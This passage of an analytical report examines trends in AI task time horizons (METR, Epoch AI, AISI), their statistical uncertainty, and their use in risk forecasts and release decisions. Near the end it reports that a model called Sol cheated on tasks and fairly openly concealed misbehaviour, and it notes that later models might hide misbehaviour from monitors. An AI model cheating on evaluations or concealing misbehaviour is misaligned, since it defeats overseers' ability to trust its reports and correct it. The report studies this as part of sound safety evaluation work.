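| 0.4 between every pair | 119–145 days | 80% |
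| 0.7 between adjacent models, fading with distance | 110–162 days | 93% |

When the correlation between models' errors fades as their abilities diverge, the order of neighbouring models becomes more reliable and the growth rate becomes less reliable. METR's argument therefore holds for errors that all the models share, but not for errors that only models of similar ability share. The interval METR published for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, is closest to the last row. This is only a hint, because METR's models aren't evenly spaced and its errors aren't all the same size.

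### Short periods

The slope becomes less certain quickly as the period gets shorter, because there are fewer models and their dates are closer to the average. If we keep only six of the 11 models, covering 1.35 years, the standard error is 2.5 times as large and the doubling time could be anywhere from 99 to 192 days.

The four record-setting models of 2025 give a doubling time of 120 days based on their real release dates. With independent errors of 0.51 doublings, the 95% range is about 77 to 280 days, so those four models alone can't distinguish METR's 89-day rate since 2024 from its 196-day rate since 2019. Correlated errors would narrow the range somewhat, but not enough to make up for the short period.

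METR ran into this problem while preparing its first paper. Kwa and colleagues began with nine models from 2023 and 2024 and found a doubling time of about six months. With the 2024 models alone it was about three months, and they judged neither result robust enough to extrapolate. They then wrote the 66 tasks that take people less than a minute, to measure GPT-2 and other early models and extend the line back to 2019. These tasks did little to help order the newest models, but they helped a lot in estimating the slope.

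METR later wrote that it doesn't matter much whether GPT-2's true horizon was 0.5 or 3 seconds, because the slope would be similar either way. This slightly understates the effect, since the difference is 2.6 doublings out of a total rise of about 11, and GPT-2 is at the start of the line, where an error changes the slope most. Still, the same uncertainty about one of the four 2025 models could make the slope useless.

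*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes a similar criticism of METR's chart. It accepts that the trend is visible over several years but argues that the measurements are too noisy to show it over shorter periods. Its example is weaker than this general point. It compares GPT-4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later and which it considers obviously more capable. On METR's older tasks, their horizons were 1.8 doublings apart, which is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the difference even if their errors are independent. METR's data therefore separate these two models fairly well, though they are less able to separate models released in the same season.

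### Errors that tilt the line

An error that varies with release date is a bigger problem for a growth rate than random noise, because adding models doesn't reduce it. If the error grows steadily by D doublings over L years, it adds D/L doublings per year to the slope. For example, a true doubling time of 131 days would look like 116 days if newer models gradually gained one false doubling over 2.7 years, and like 89 days if they gained it over nine months.

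The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 was an error of this kind. A penalty had made every success curve too flat. A flatter curve predicts that a weak model will pass some of the many long tasks it fails, and the fit compensates by shortening that model's horizon. It also predicts that a strong model will fail some short tasks it passes, so the fit lengthens the strong model's horizon. Since newer models are usually stronger, the mistake lowered the early end of the trend line and raised the recent end.

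The mistake had little effect on the growth rate. Correcting it lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, so it had raised them by up to 0.32 doublings. An error of that size, building up steadily over the 2.7 years of the worked example, would shorten the estimated doubling time from 131 days to about 126. METR's own rate since 2023 also barely changed after the correction. But METR's bootstrap interval could not have revealed the mistake, because every refit used the same penalty.

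Errors in the human times can have a larger effect. Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons on SWE-bench Verified, where the task lengths are annotators' estimates. For models from 2024, horizons doubled about every 70 days on it, compared with every 104 days on METR's own tasks. The annotators particularly underestimated how long the easiest tasks take people, which probably made the weaker, older models' horizons too short and the trend too steep. To explain the whole difference, though, this bias would have to shorten a model's horizon by a further factor of about three for each year older the model is. Some of the difference may come from the type of task.

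METR's own suite has the same weakness among its longest tasks, most of which have only estimated lengths. Only the newest models' horizons depend heavily on these tasks, so a systematic error in the estimates would change the slope of the trend line. This is why Cunningham warns about the apparent speed-up in 2025.

Saturation affects the newest models too. Claude Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings instead of 0.51. If the last of the 11 models in the example had an error that large, that model alone would account for nearly half of the variance in the slope. The line could tilt in either direction. Failures on easy tasks can make a strong model's measured horizon too long, while a limit on the longest horizon the suite can measure would make the newest models' horizons too short. We could give models with noisier estimates less weight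 in the regression, but the estimate of the current growth rate would then depend more on older models.

Reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks could cause another error that varies with a model's release date. All of METR's tasks are scored automatically, and METR notes that this training makes it hard to write such tasks without overestimating performance on real work. Early models had little of this training, so the overestimate has probably grown over time. If so, the slope may be right for automatically scored tasks but too steep for work in general.

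An error that varies with a model's capability can also leave the long-run slope almost unchanged. Fithian's analysis, which found little difference in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, changed the estimates most for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates were outside METR's 95% intervals, while those for the strongest models hardly changed. The six models are near the middle of the trend line fitted to models since 2019, where errors have little effect on the slope, but at the start of the lines fitted since 2023 and 2024, where errors have a large effect. The same analysis estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these ability scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's trend may therefore be a better record of growing ability than of growing task length.

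### Why a high rank correlation says little about neighbours

People often compare two series with a rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the models in exactly the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. For n models without ties, it is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take the five models from November 2025 to March 2026 for which both Epoch AI and METR have published intervals. GPT-5.4's two ranks differ by three places, three other models' by one, and Claude Opus 4.5's not at all. The squared differences add up to 12, so the rank correlation is only 0.4.

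Suppose we add six older models that are weaker than these five and that both series put in the same order. The squared differences still add up to 12, but n is now 11, so the rank correlation rises to 0.95, even though the two series agree no better than before about the newest five models. If we instead took one ranking of 11 models and swapped the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, we would reverse five pairs of neighbours, and the correlation with the original order would also be 0.95.

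An ordinary correlation between scores has the same problem. If two organisations each measured the 11 models in the worked example with independent errors of 0.51 doublings, their results would correlate at about 0.96. For five models released a month apart, equally accurate measurements would correlate at only about 0.3. The true differences between models are much larger than the errors over 2.7 years but smaller than them over four months. This is how Epoch AI's conversion into METR-style horizons could fit many models closely and still get the order of three late-2025 models wrong.

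## Deciding whether two agreeing series are separate evidence

Epoch AI found a speed-up in 2024 in both its own index and METR's horizons. How much the second finding adds depends on whether errors in the two series are independent. If we assume even starting odds, no missed speed-ups and the 38% false-alarm rate from Ho and colleagues' simulations, one detection makes a real speed-up 72% likely. A second detection with the same false-alarm rate raises that to 87% if false alarms are independent, but leaves it at 72% if the same error causes both.

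Two series can agree because both track real progress, because they test the same models on similar work, or because they share a flaw. More than one of these can be true at once, and each needs a different check:

- **Real progress:** see whether the agreement holds among models released at about the same time. Any two rising series will correlate over several years.
- **Similar work:** list the tasks, human timings and scores that the two series have in common, then look for a series from another field.
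- **A shared flaw:** describe the flaw precisely enough to predict which measures it would distort, then look at a measure that should be free of it.

### One ability behind many benchmarks

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they have in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model that is good at mathematics is therefore usually good at coding too. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one large component in the scores and a second that is barely distinguishable from noise. Models high on the second component are good at tasks that involve taking actions, but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics.

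The common factor also links Epoch's scores to METR's. Ho and colleagues' capability scores, which average results across many subjects, predicted the logarithm of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough models in common. SWE-bench Verified tests software work, as METR does, but its predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon for every model.

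However, release dates alone could produce a fit this close. If two scores both rise with release date but otherwise have nothing in common, their correlation is the product of their correlations with date. Two series that each have an R² of 0.92 with release date would have a correlation of 0.92 with each other, which is an R² of 0.85. Epoch gives a similar warning about its own rank correlations, since some of the benchmarks cover models released years apart.

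Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether benchmarks agree only because newer models score higher on all of them. Zhu removed the release-date trend from scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The leading factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with an interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, but Zhu's test for the number of factors found exactly one both before and after the adjustment. Release date alone therefore doesn't explain the common factor. The check is also strict, because later models really are better, and removing the date trend removes that progress too.

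*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. This agrees with Zhu's figure but is not separate confirmation, because both analyses took their scores from the same leaderboard, Artificial Analysis. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found an exception to the general pattern, a correlation of just 0.04 between HumanEval, which tests code writing, and MMLU-Pro, which tests difficult general knowledge, though the paper's minimum for any pair of benchmarks was only five models.

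A common factor makes similar growth rates more likely, but it also makes each additional series less informative. If METR's horizons and the ECI mostly measure the same general ability, their agreement is good evidence that this ability is growing but weak evidence about skills that neither tests. Their data aren't fully separate either. Epoch used METR's results to fit its conversion from points to doublings, and its analysis of METR's trend uses horizons that, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, come directly from METR.

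### Could one artefact explain both speed-ups?

Agreement between two series may be a shared artefact because people design tests for the best models of their day. METR says it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Since 2024, many new benchmarks have focused on mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning, which particularly suit reasoning models.

A critic of both measures argues that this skewed Epoch's index toward reasoning models. The more reasoning tests the index contains, the more its general score reflects reasoning, so reasoning models gain more points than they would have on the older mix of tests. The newer benchmarks also separate models more sharply. Their fitted slopes, the α in Epoch's formula, are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of benchmarks from before 2024. The critic found that they are about twice as steep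 without the fit's penalty on extreme values.

Underestimating a benchmark's slope can exaggerate progress. Suppose the true slope is 2 and the best score rises from 50% to 88%, a gain of one unit of capability. If the penalty pulls the fitted slope down to 1.5, the same scores look like a gain of 1.33 units. In practice, results on other benchmarks would limit the error, so the example shows only its direction.

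The apparent speed-up in METR's suite may come from the shift from single-step tasks to longer ones, which require many steps to go right. If a model's success rate per step rises from 98% to 99%, its results on single-step tasks hardly change, but its success rate on a task of 50 independent steps rises from 36% to 61%. Steady improvement could therefore look like a speed-up once models had mastered single steps. The critic points out that METR's scores start rising faster at about this point, when models pass around a quarter of the tasks.

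This mechanism is plausible, and it fits the lack of acceleration on WeirdML V2, which doesn't join older tests to newer ones. But it needs two different distortions to take effect at about the same time: a changing mix of benchmarks at Epoch and a join between task collections at METR. Part of the METR effect is also hard to call an artefact, because a model that can complete 50 steps in a row is much more useful than one that usually fails partway through, even if its success rate per step has barely changed.

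Two refits would test the argument. Epoch could recalculate its index using only benchmarks released before 2024, covering the period when those still separate the best models. METR could refit its results with one slope for the single-step tasks and another for the rest. Fithian's reanalysis doesn't settle this, because it lets difficulty vary with task length but assumes every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply.

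### What AISI's cyber series adds

AISI's cyber series is the best evidence against the artefact argument. It uses its own tasks and human timings, so a change in Epoch's mix of benchmarks or a mistake in METR's human times could not affect it. Its doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024 is close to the 4.2 months in METR's data.

This is good evidence for the recent growth rate but weaker evidence that growth sped up in 2024, because a trend line that begins in late 2024 has no earlier slope to compare with. AISI's older estimate of eight months goes back to 2023, but it relied on different task lengths.

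AISI's series could share some of METR's problems. METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, so the two overlap in subject. The effect of long chains of steps could appear in any suite that runs from short tasks to long ones, including AISI's. Both organisations have few human timings for their longest tasks. The cyber results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that Epoch's choice of benchmarks created the fast recent rate, but much weaker evidence against an error common to time horizons.

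### Do other fields improve at the same rate?

When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. But in visual computer use, where a model operates programs by looking at the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, which METR attributes partly to poor perception. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), citing the same METR study, reports that computer-use horizons are growing at similar rates to those in software and reasoning.

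A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If horizons in both fields double every four months, computer use stays 21 to 27 months behind software. If computer-use horizons double every six months instead, they gain four doublings in two years while software gains six, so the ratio between them quadruples. Growth could look "similar" in both cases on a chart with few models, but the forecasts would be very different.

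Doubling times are also hard to compare between fields because human time predicts difficulty better in some fields than in others. Fithian notes that METR found only a weak link between human time and success on video-understanding tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, found that AI agents had difficulty with 76% of the tasks that are hard for people and 44% of the tasks that are easy for people. It concludes that time-horizon trends from software only partly apply to computer use.

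A doubling time can be misleading, as the largest comparison with ordinary work shows. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers graded AI answers to more than 6,000 text-based tasks from many occupations. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. The task length that models could handle at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's 4.3 months since 2023. Yet on tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose only from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

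But success in these data hardly depends on task length. Making a task ten times as long lowers a 60% success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. Because the curve of success against task length is so flat, a small improvement at every length greatly increases the length at which the success rate is 60%. Mertens and colleagues warn about this and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. They estimate that METR's curve is four times as steep. With a curve that steep, the same yearly improvement in the odds of success would give a doubling time of about 11 months.

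Ordinary text-based work improved faster than METR's software tasks when measured by doubling time, but much more slowly when measured by the odds of success on tasks of a fixed length. In the worker-graded data, those odds improved by a factor of about 1.4 a year. On METR's tasks, horizons have grown 6.9-fold a year since 2023. With the typical β of 0.8 to 1, that means the odds improved five- to sevenfold a year. The exact ratio between the two rates means little because the periods and conditions differ, but comparing only the doubling times would be misleading.

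The speed of progress in a field has a general part and a part specific to that field. Zhu's results suggest that the general part is large, at least for differences between models on benchmarks. A simple average of the other benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in scores on four tests of professional and multi-step work, and using three factors raised this to 81%. With a different family of prediction methods, however, three factors predicted less well than the average. Mertens and colleagues also found that newer models improved by broadly similar amounts across most groups of occupations. METR's software tasks and AISI's cyber tasks may also share much of the specific part, because developers train heavily on code. Their agreement therefore can't show how fast a field would improve without that training.

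### What an independent confirmation would need

A more independent test would use new tasks, new human timings and work that a program can't easily grade. Grading matters because work that is easy to check is also easy to train on, a principle that *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites as Wei's "verifier's rule". METR has also found that performance drops substantially when it judges the work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring.

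Mertens and colleagues come closest to such a test, since their tasks, human times and graders are all separate from METR's. But the workers reported how long tasks take rather than being timed. Each prompt contained all the information needed, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words, so the study leaves out work that involves exploring files or going back and forth with other people. Its trend also starts in the second quarter of 2024, too late to show whether progress sped up that spring.

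To test the speed-up itself, researchers would have to run models from before and after 2024 on the same tasks under the same conditions. Zhu points out that a leaderboard can't supply this comparison. Some tasks would have to be easy enough for GPT-4 and others hard enough for current models, and researchers would have to fix the mix before seeing the results. Graders shouldn't know which model produced an answer. The study should also report success rates at fixed task lengths alongside any doubling time, so that readers don't mistake a flat curve for fast progress. Human grading would make the study expensive. Mertens and colleagues collected over 60,000 evaluations for a trend that covers only six quarters.

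## Choosing between growth rate and model placement in a risk forecast

A forecast of when AI will reach some level of capability needs a starting point and a speed. If the best model has a horizon of h, the threshold is a horizon of H, and horizons double every d days, then

doublings remaining: n = log₂(H/h)

days to the threshold: T = n × d.

If the model's true horizon is twice the measured one, the threshold is one doubling closer and the forecast date moves earlier by one doubling time, however far off it was. An error in the growth rate has a larger effect when more doublings are left. If each doubling takes 20% longer than estimated, every remaining doubling adds to the delay.

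If the threshold is n doublings away and each doubling takes d days, a placement error of s doublings moves the forecast date by s × d days, and a relative error of r in the doubling time moves it by r × n × d days. The two shifts are equal when n = s/r. METR's 95% intervals for single models have usually reached about a factor of two in each direction, or one doubling. Kwa and colleagues give a doubling time of 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240, or roughly 19% either way. With those values, the growth rate matters more once the threshold is over five doublings away, which means a horizon more than 32 times today's.

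The table uses the 131-day doubling time that METR (2026) estimated for models since 2023.

| Doublings remaining | Forecast | Shift from a placement error of one doubling | Shift from a 20% error in the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 262 days | 131 days | 52 days |
| 5 | 655 days | 131 days | 131 days |
| 10 | 1,310 days | 131 days | 262 days |

This is why Kwa and colleagues could say that their long-range prediction would hold despite very large errors in the absolute horizons. If every horizon were ten times too long, the threshold would be 3.3 doublings further away. At 207 days per doubling, that delays the date by a little under two years. An error of that size is tolerable in a forecast for the next decade, but it would make a forecast for next year useless.

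Nobody knows at what horizon a particular danger begins, and an error in the assumed threshold affects the forecast in the same way as a placement error, because the formula uses only the ratio H/h. If the danger begins at a quarter of the assumed length, the date comes forward by two doubling times. Very long horizons are also poorly defined. METR points out that its tasks are all self-contained, while most human projects lasting months involve other people. A three-year horizon could therefore mean doing a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager or doing it alone, and no task in the suite distinguishes the two.

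A forecaster also has to choose whether to start from the newest model or from the trend line. The line pools many measurements, so random errors affect it less. In the earlier example with 11 models, the newest model's horizon has a standard deviation of 0.51 doublings, compared with 0.29 for the line's value on the same date. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, which was above the long-run trend. If the horizon doubles every 207 days from there, it reaches 167 hours around the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues extended the fitted line instead and got a central estimate of mid-2029. The line is a better starting point than o3 if o3's result was partly luck, but not if o3 belonged to a new, faster trend.

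### A worked case: one working month

Kwa and colleagues set their threshold at 167 hours, a month of full-time work, for two reasons. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month for a task would be better than humans at founding startups, writing large applications and making scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly how long a new employee takes to become useful, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn how a company works, as people do. Their forecast covers only software tasks, which is a less demanding standard than Ngo's.

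GPT-5.6 Sol is a good test case because its measured horizon depends heavily on how METR scores cheating. The horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating attempts as failures and 71 hours if it excludes them. METR considers neither number robust, so the results below illustrate the formula and shouldn't be used as forecasts.

| Starting horizon | Days per doubling | Doublings remaining | Days to 167 hours | Date, counting from 26 June 2026 |
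|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 131 | 3.9 | 509 | Mid-November 2027 |
| 71 hours | 131 | 1.2 | 162 | Early December 2026 |
| 11.3 hours | 89 | 3.9 | 346 | Early June 2027 |

Changing the starting horizon brings the date forward by 347 days, while switching to METR's faster post-2024 growth rate brings it forward by 163. Model placement matters about twice as much here, even though the two growth rates differ by a third. If METR counts the cheating attempts as successes, Sol's horizon is over 270 hours and the model has already passed the threshold.

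Apart from the scoring rule, the starting point is also uncertain because the interval around the 11.3-hour estimate runs from 5 to 40 hours. At 131 days per doubling, that range puts a 167-hour threshold anywhere from 270 to 663 days away. The choice between the two growth rates would matter more than the choice between 11.3 and 71 hours only if the threshold were at least about eight doublings away, at around 3,500 hours or 21 months of full-time work. Someone forecasting a threshold as close as 167 hours would learn more from additional long tasks and a better way to handle cheating than from a more precise growth rate.

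### When the growth rate itself changes

The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Suppose instead that each takes q times as long as the one before. The total is then

T = d × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q).

Let q be the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. With a first doubling of 131 days, four doublings take 451 days if q = 0.9, 524 if q = 1, and 608 if q = 1.1, a spread of about five months. Ten doublings take 853, 1,310 and 2,088 days, a spread of more than three years. If q stays below one, the total time can't exceed d/(1 − q), where d is the first doubling time, so the formula gives an infinite horizon after a finite time. For q = 0.9, that time is 1,310 days.

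Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's time-horizon paper, thinks there is a good argument that an artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, in which case growth must eventually become faster than exponential. But there is little evidence on when that would happen or how sharply growth would speed up. The AI Futures model, which forecasts when AI will automate coding and then AI research, has a parameter for how the difficulty of each doubling of the time horizon changes. According to Kwa's note for METR, changing that parameter alone can move the arrival of the first "Automated Coder" between 2028 and 2050. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

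The 19% range for the growth rate describes how well we know the past rate, so it doesn't account for future changes. Kwa and colleagues expect training for agent work and the automation of AI research to speed up the trend, and limits on computing power to slow it down. Their 80% interval for when AI reaches the month-long threshold is about two years wide, but it leaves out future changes in the trend and differences between their tasks and real work, which they consider the source of most of their uncertainty. If we widen the growth-rate error to 40% to allow for changes in the trend, it exceeds a placement error of one doubling after 2.5 doublings instead of five.

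### Which number a decision needs

Governments and companies may need years to replace vulnerable software or train security staff, so they need to know roughly how capable AI will be when they finish. The growth rate matters most for this. AISI tracks the speed of cyber progress partly to inform how governments prepare, and it works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, argues that they should watch the slope more than the latest point, and that it doesn't matter whether the best model's horizon is 12 or 16 hours. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon would grow from 12 to 16 hours in 54 days.

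The starting point can still matter for plans of this length. With a doubling time of around seven months, the explainer predicts that AI will manage tasks that take people a week in 2028, a month in 2029 and a year in 2031. The same rate produces dates roughly a year earlier if we start from the 12-hour horizon the explainer gives for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The explainer's dates are presumably based on the long-run trend line, which is well below Opus 4.6.

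Kwa argues that horizons spanning several orders of magnitude show the slope, or rate of improvement, even though each one is imprecise. He puts most weight on the slope and the date it implied for month-long tasks, 2030. His argument doesn't guarantee that the rate will hold. At the growth rate METR estimates for the period since 2023, even Sol's lowest horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of work, more than two years before 2030.

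The decision to release a particular model depends on its placement. Many developers have committed to safety frameworks that set capability thresholds in advance and require stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. A growth rate can't show whether a particular model has reached a threshold. METR concluded that Sol didn't meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI supplied some of the evidence and had the right to review METR's post before publication.

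Such thresholds describe effects in the world, so someone has to connect them to a horizon. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, METR considered whether AI could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. The greatest possible speed-up is

1 / (share of the original working time that people still have to spend).

If checking and correcting the AI's code takes 10% as long as writing it by hand, the speed-up can't exceed tenfold, however good the model is. METR thinks detailed review takes longer than that in at least some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would require nearly full automation of engineering with minimal oversight. Doubling the time horizon also doesn't double the amount of work automated. Kwa notes that a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer.

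A rough placement is good enough when the model is far below the threshold. METR put Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short to pose the catastrophic risks it was assessing. The top of the interval was still 1.8 doublings short of 20 hours. Sol's interval of 5 to 40 hours includes 20 hours, so the same argument doesn't work for Sol. This doesn't show that Sol is dangerous, because METR chose 20 hours as a level it considered safe and didn't claim that danger starts there.

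The test also has to measure long enough time horizons. On METR's older suite, a hypothetical agent that matched the best result of any tested agent on every task had a horizon of only about 10 hours. That suite could show that a model was well below 20 hours, but it couldn't reliably show that a model had passed 20 hours.

Release decisions need the growth rate as well, because developers keep improving their models and may use them internally before anyone outside can test them. A developer that tests every so often could require a safety margin, in doublings, of

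placement error + (days until the next test) / d.

If tests are six months apart and the horizon doubles every 131 days, allowing for a placement error of one doubling brings the margin to 2.4 doublings. With a threshold of 167 hours, the developer could then wait six months only if the current model's horizon were below about 32 hours. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, that limit falls to about 20 hours.

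For a company choosing between two close rivals, the growth rate doesn't show which is better, and the published horizons are too uncertain to settle it. When METR recalculated its results in the Codex-Max evaluation without seven faulty tasks, the horizons of both Codex-Max and GPT-5 rose by about 28%. The ratio between the models stayed the same, but a 28% rise would bring any threshold date forward by 47 days. The company would learn more by running both models on the same sample of its own work, including plenty of tasks that each model sometimes fails.

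A change in the growth rate can also be evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Since Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic has included its own version of the ECI in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that the index uses Epoch AI's method and adds results from Anthropic's internal benchmarks. If AI tools are making Anthropic's researchers faster, its models' scores should start rising more steeply. The useful figure is the ratio of the new slope to the old one, which Anthropic put at 1.7 and METR later put at 1.9.

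That ratio of slopes doesn't depend on where the scale is anchored. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic accidentally gave the score of 130 to the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original, then corrected this in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. Such a mistake rescales all the scores in the same way, so the ratio stays the same, but comparisons with a fixed score or with Epoch's index would be wrong.

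Even a correct ratio doesn't show what caused the speed-up, since larger training runs or catching up with a rival would also make the line steeper. If AI tools made overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, as Todd estimated, most of a 1.9-fold speed-up would have some other cause. Someone would have to measure how much time the tools save researchers to isolate their effect.

### How forecasts based on the trend have done

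When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it judged that, unless the trend broke, further incremental development was very unlikely to lead to AI that could automate AI research or survive on its own outside human control. Codex-Max, three months later, was consistent with that judgment. Its time horizon was between the values predicted by seven-month and four-month doubling times, and within the 95% intervals of both. The result supported steady growth but couldn't show which rate was right.

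METR then made a numerical forecast for the next six months. It resampled its data many times, each time estimating the growth rate of OpenAI's models and Codex-Max's horizon and projecting forward from both. It dated Codex-Max's ability to before the model's release, since OpenAI might already have had equally capable models in house. It took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for each future date as the worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Much of this comes from uncertainty about Codex-Max's own horizon, because the upper end of its interval is about halfway, measured in doublings, from the central estimate to the worst case.

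OpenAI's public models stayed below that limit. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of about 6.5 hours in February, and GPT-5.4 had one of about 5.7 hours in March. But a limit that high should almost always hold, so this only weakly supports the growth rate behind it. A central forecast would have been too high. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes on the version 1.1 tasks, doubling every 131 days would have given nearly 11 hours by the time of GPT-5.4, and even the slower rate since 2019 would have given about 7.5 hours. Both forecasts are within GPT-5.4's interval of 3.1 to 12.8 hours, so measurement error could explain the miss.

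The limit would have worked badly for the industry as a whole. METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, about 14.5 hours, was already above it. The corrected estimate of 12 hours was within the limit, but Mythos Preview followed in April and reached the most that METR's tasks can measure. METR's forecast covered only OpenAI's models, which suits an evaluation of OpenAI, but a government preparing for the best model from any company would need a forecast that covers every company's models.

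GPT-5 also tested the expectation that growth would be faster than exponential. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, relied on a model in which each doubling takes less time than the last. In a forum thread by tdko about whether GPT-5 had refuted this, the *AI 2027* team replied that the result did not strongly contradict their central path to superhuman coding in March 2027. They had found a fault in how their model handled AI's contribution to research. Fixing it improved the fit to past data but made the prediction for GPT-5 slightly worse.

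One model could hardly show whether doublings are getting faster. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, two doublings take 249 days instead of 262, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's horizon. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concluded that the lack of unusually fast progress in 2025 made full automation of AI research before 2028 less likely, and that most of the remaining paths to it needed a large breakthrough. The same results gave some reason to trust a fairly fast METR trend over a longer period, which could make automation by 2033 more likely, but the author thought other evidence outweighed this.

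Forecasters who relied on judgment underestimated how soon the next jump would come. The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) began on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. It asked how long the record would be by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours from AI experts, 3.5 from superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 18 minutes longer than that, with more than seven months still to go.

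These answers imply that going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December takes a doubling every seven months, the rate in METR's original paper. With AISI's estimate of a 4.2-month doubling time for METR's 80% horizons, the forecast would have been about 6 hours. A forecaster using the faster rate still wouldn't have predicted a doubling by early May, but would have seen one in 2026 as routine.

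The experts' forecasts imply much slower growth after that. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, while the superforecasters' was 2028. If the horizon grows from 1.5 hours to eight no earlier than January 2030, each doubling takes at least 18 months, which is less than half the speed implied by the experts' forecast for 2026. They may have expected a sharp slowdown, but these are medians of answers to separate questions, so they needn't describe what any one expert believed. Asking forecasters directly for a doubling time would expose such a mismatch.

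### Why a capability trend is not a trend in harm

AISI states that its doubling time does not show when AI will reach a particular capability threshold, or how well models would do against defended systems. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses. In METR's formula, the odds of success are (h/t)^β, where h is the model's horizon and t is the length of the task. If attackers' horizons double every four months but better defences double the time an attack takes over the same period, h/t stays constant, and so do the odds of a successful attack, even though capability keeps growing. If defences don't improve, the odds rise with the horizon.

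Harm can also increase without any change in the horizon. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them up. That rule is sensible for measuring difficulty, but a thousand one-hour break-ins could do enormous damage. The number of break-ins depends on the price of running the model and who has access to it.

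Other kinds of harm require success rates far above 50%. An attacker who can keep trying may tolerate frequent failures, but an AI system hiding from the police and fraud investigators might be caught after one, which is why METR expects independent survival to require much greater robustness than its tasks do. With β = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours succeeds 98% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Horizons at such high success rates are also very hard to measure. Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

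AI models have often performed better on benchmarks than on practical tasks. METR observed that agents able to solve hour-long coding problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In a study from early 2025, when the best models had horizons of about an hour, METR found that AI gave experienced open-source developers little or no productivity gain, even on short tasks. METR therefore treats its horizons as a rough upper limit on what agents can do in the real world.

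A capability limit is reassuring only while models are too weak to cause the harm in question. METR concentrated on Sol's capabilities because it considers them the main limit on catastrophic loss of control for now. As capabilities grow, it expects alignment to matter more, meaning whether a model tries to do what people intend. Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring caught this. If a later model has fewer such incidents, it may be behaving better or concealing its misbehaviour better, and METR says evaluators can't tell which from an ordinary pre-release test. AISI plans to add active defences to the simulated networks it uses to test cyberattacks, so future results will also depend on how well defenders respond.
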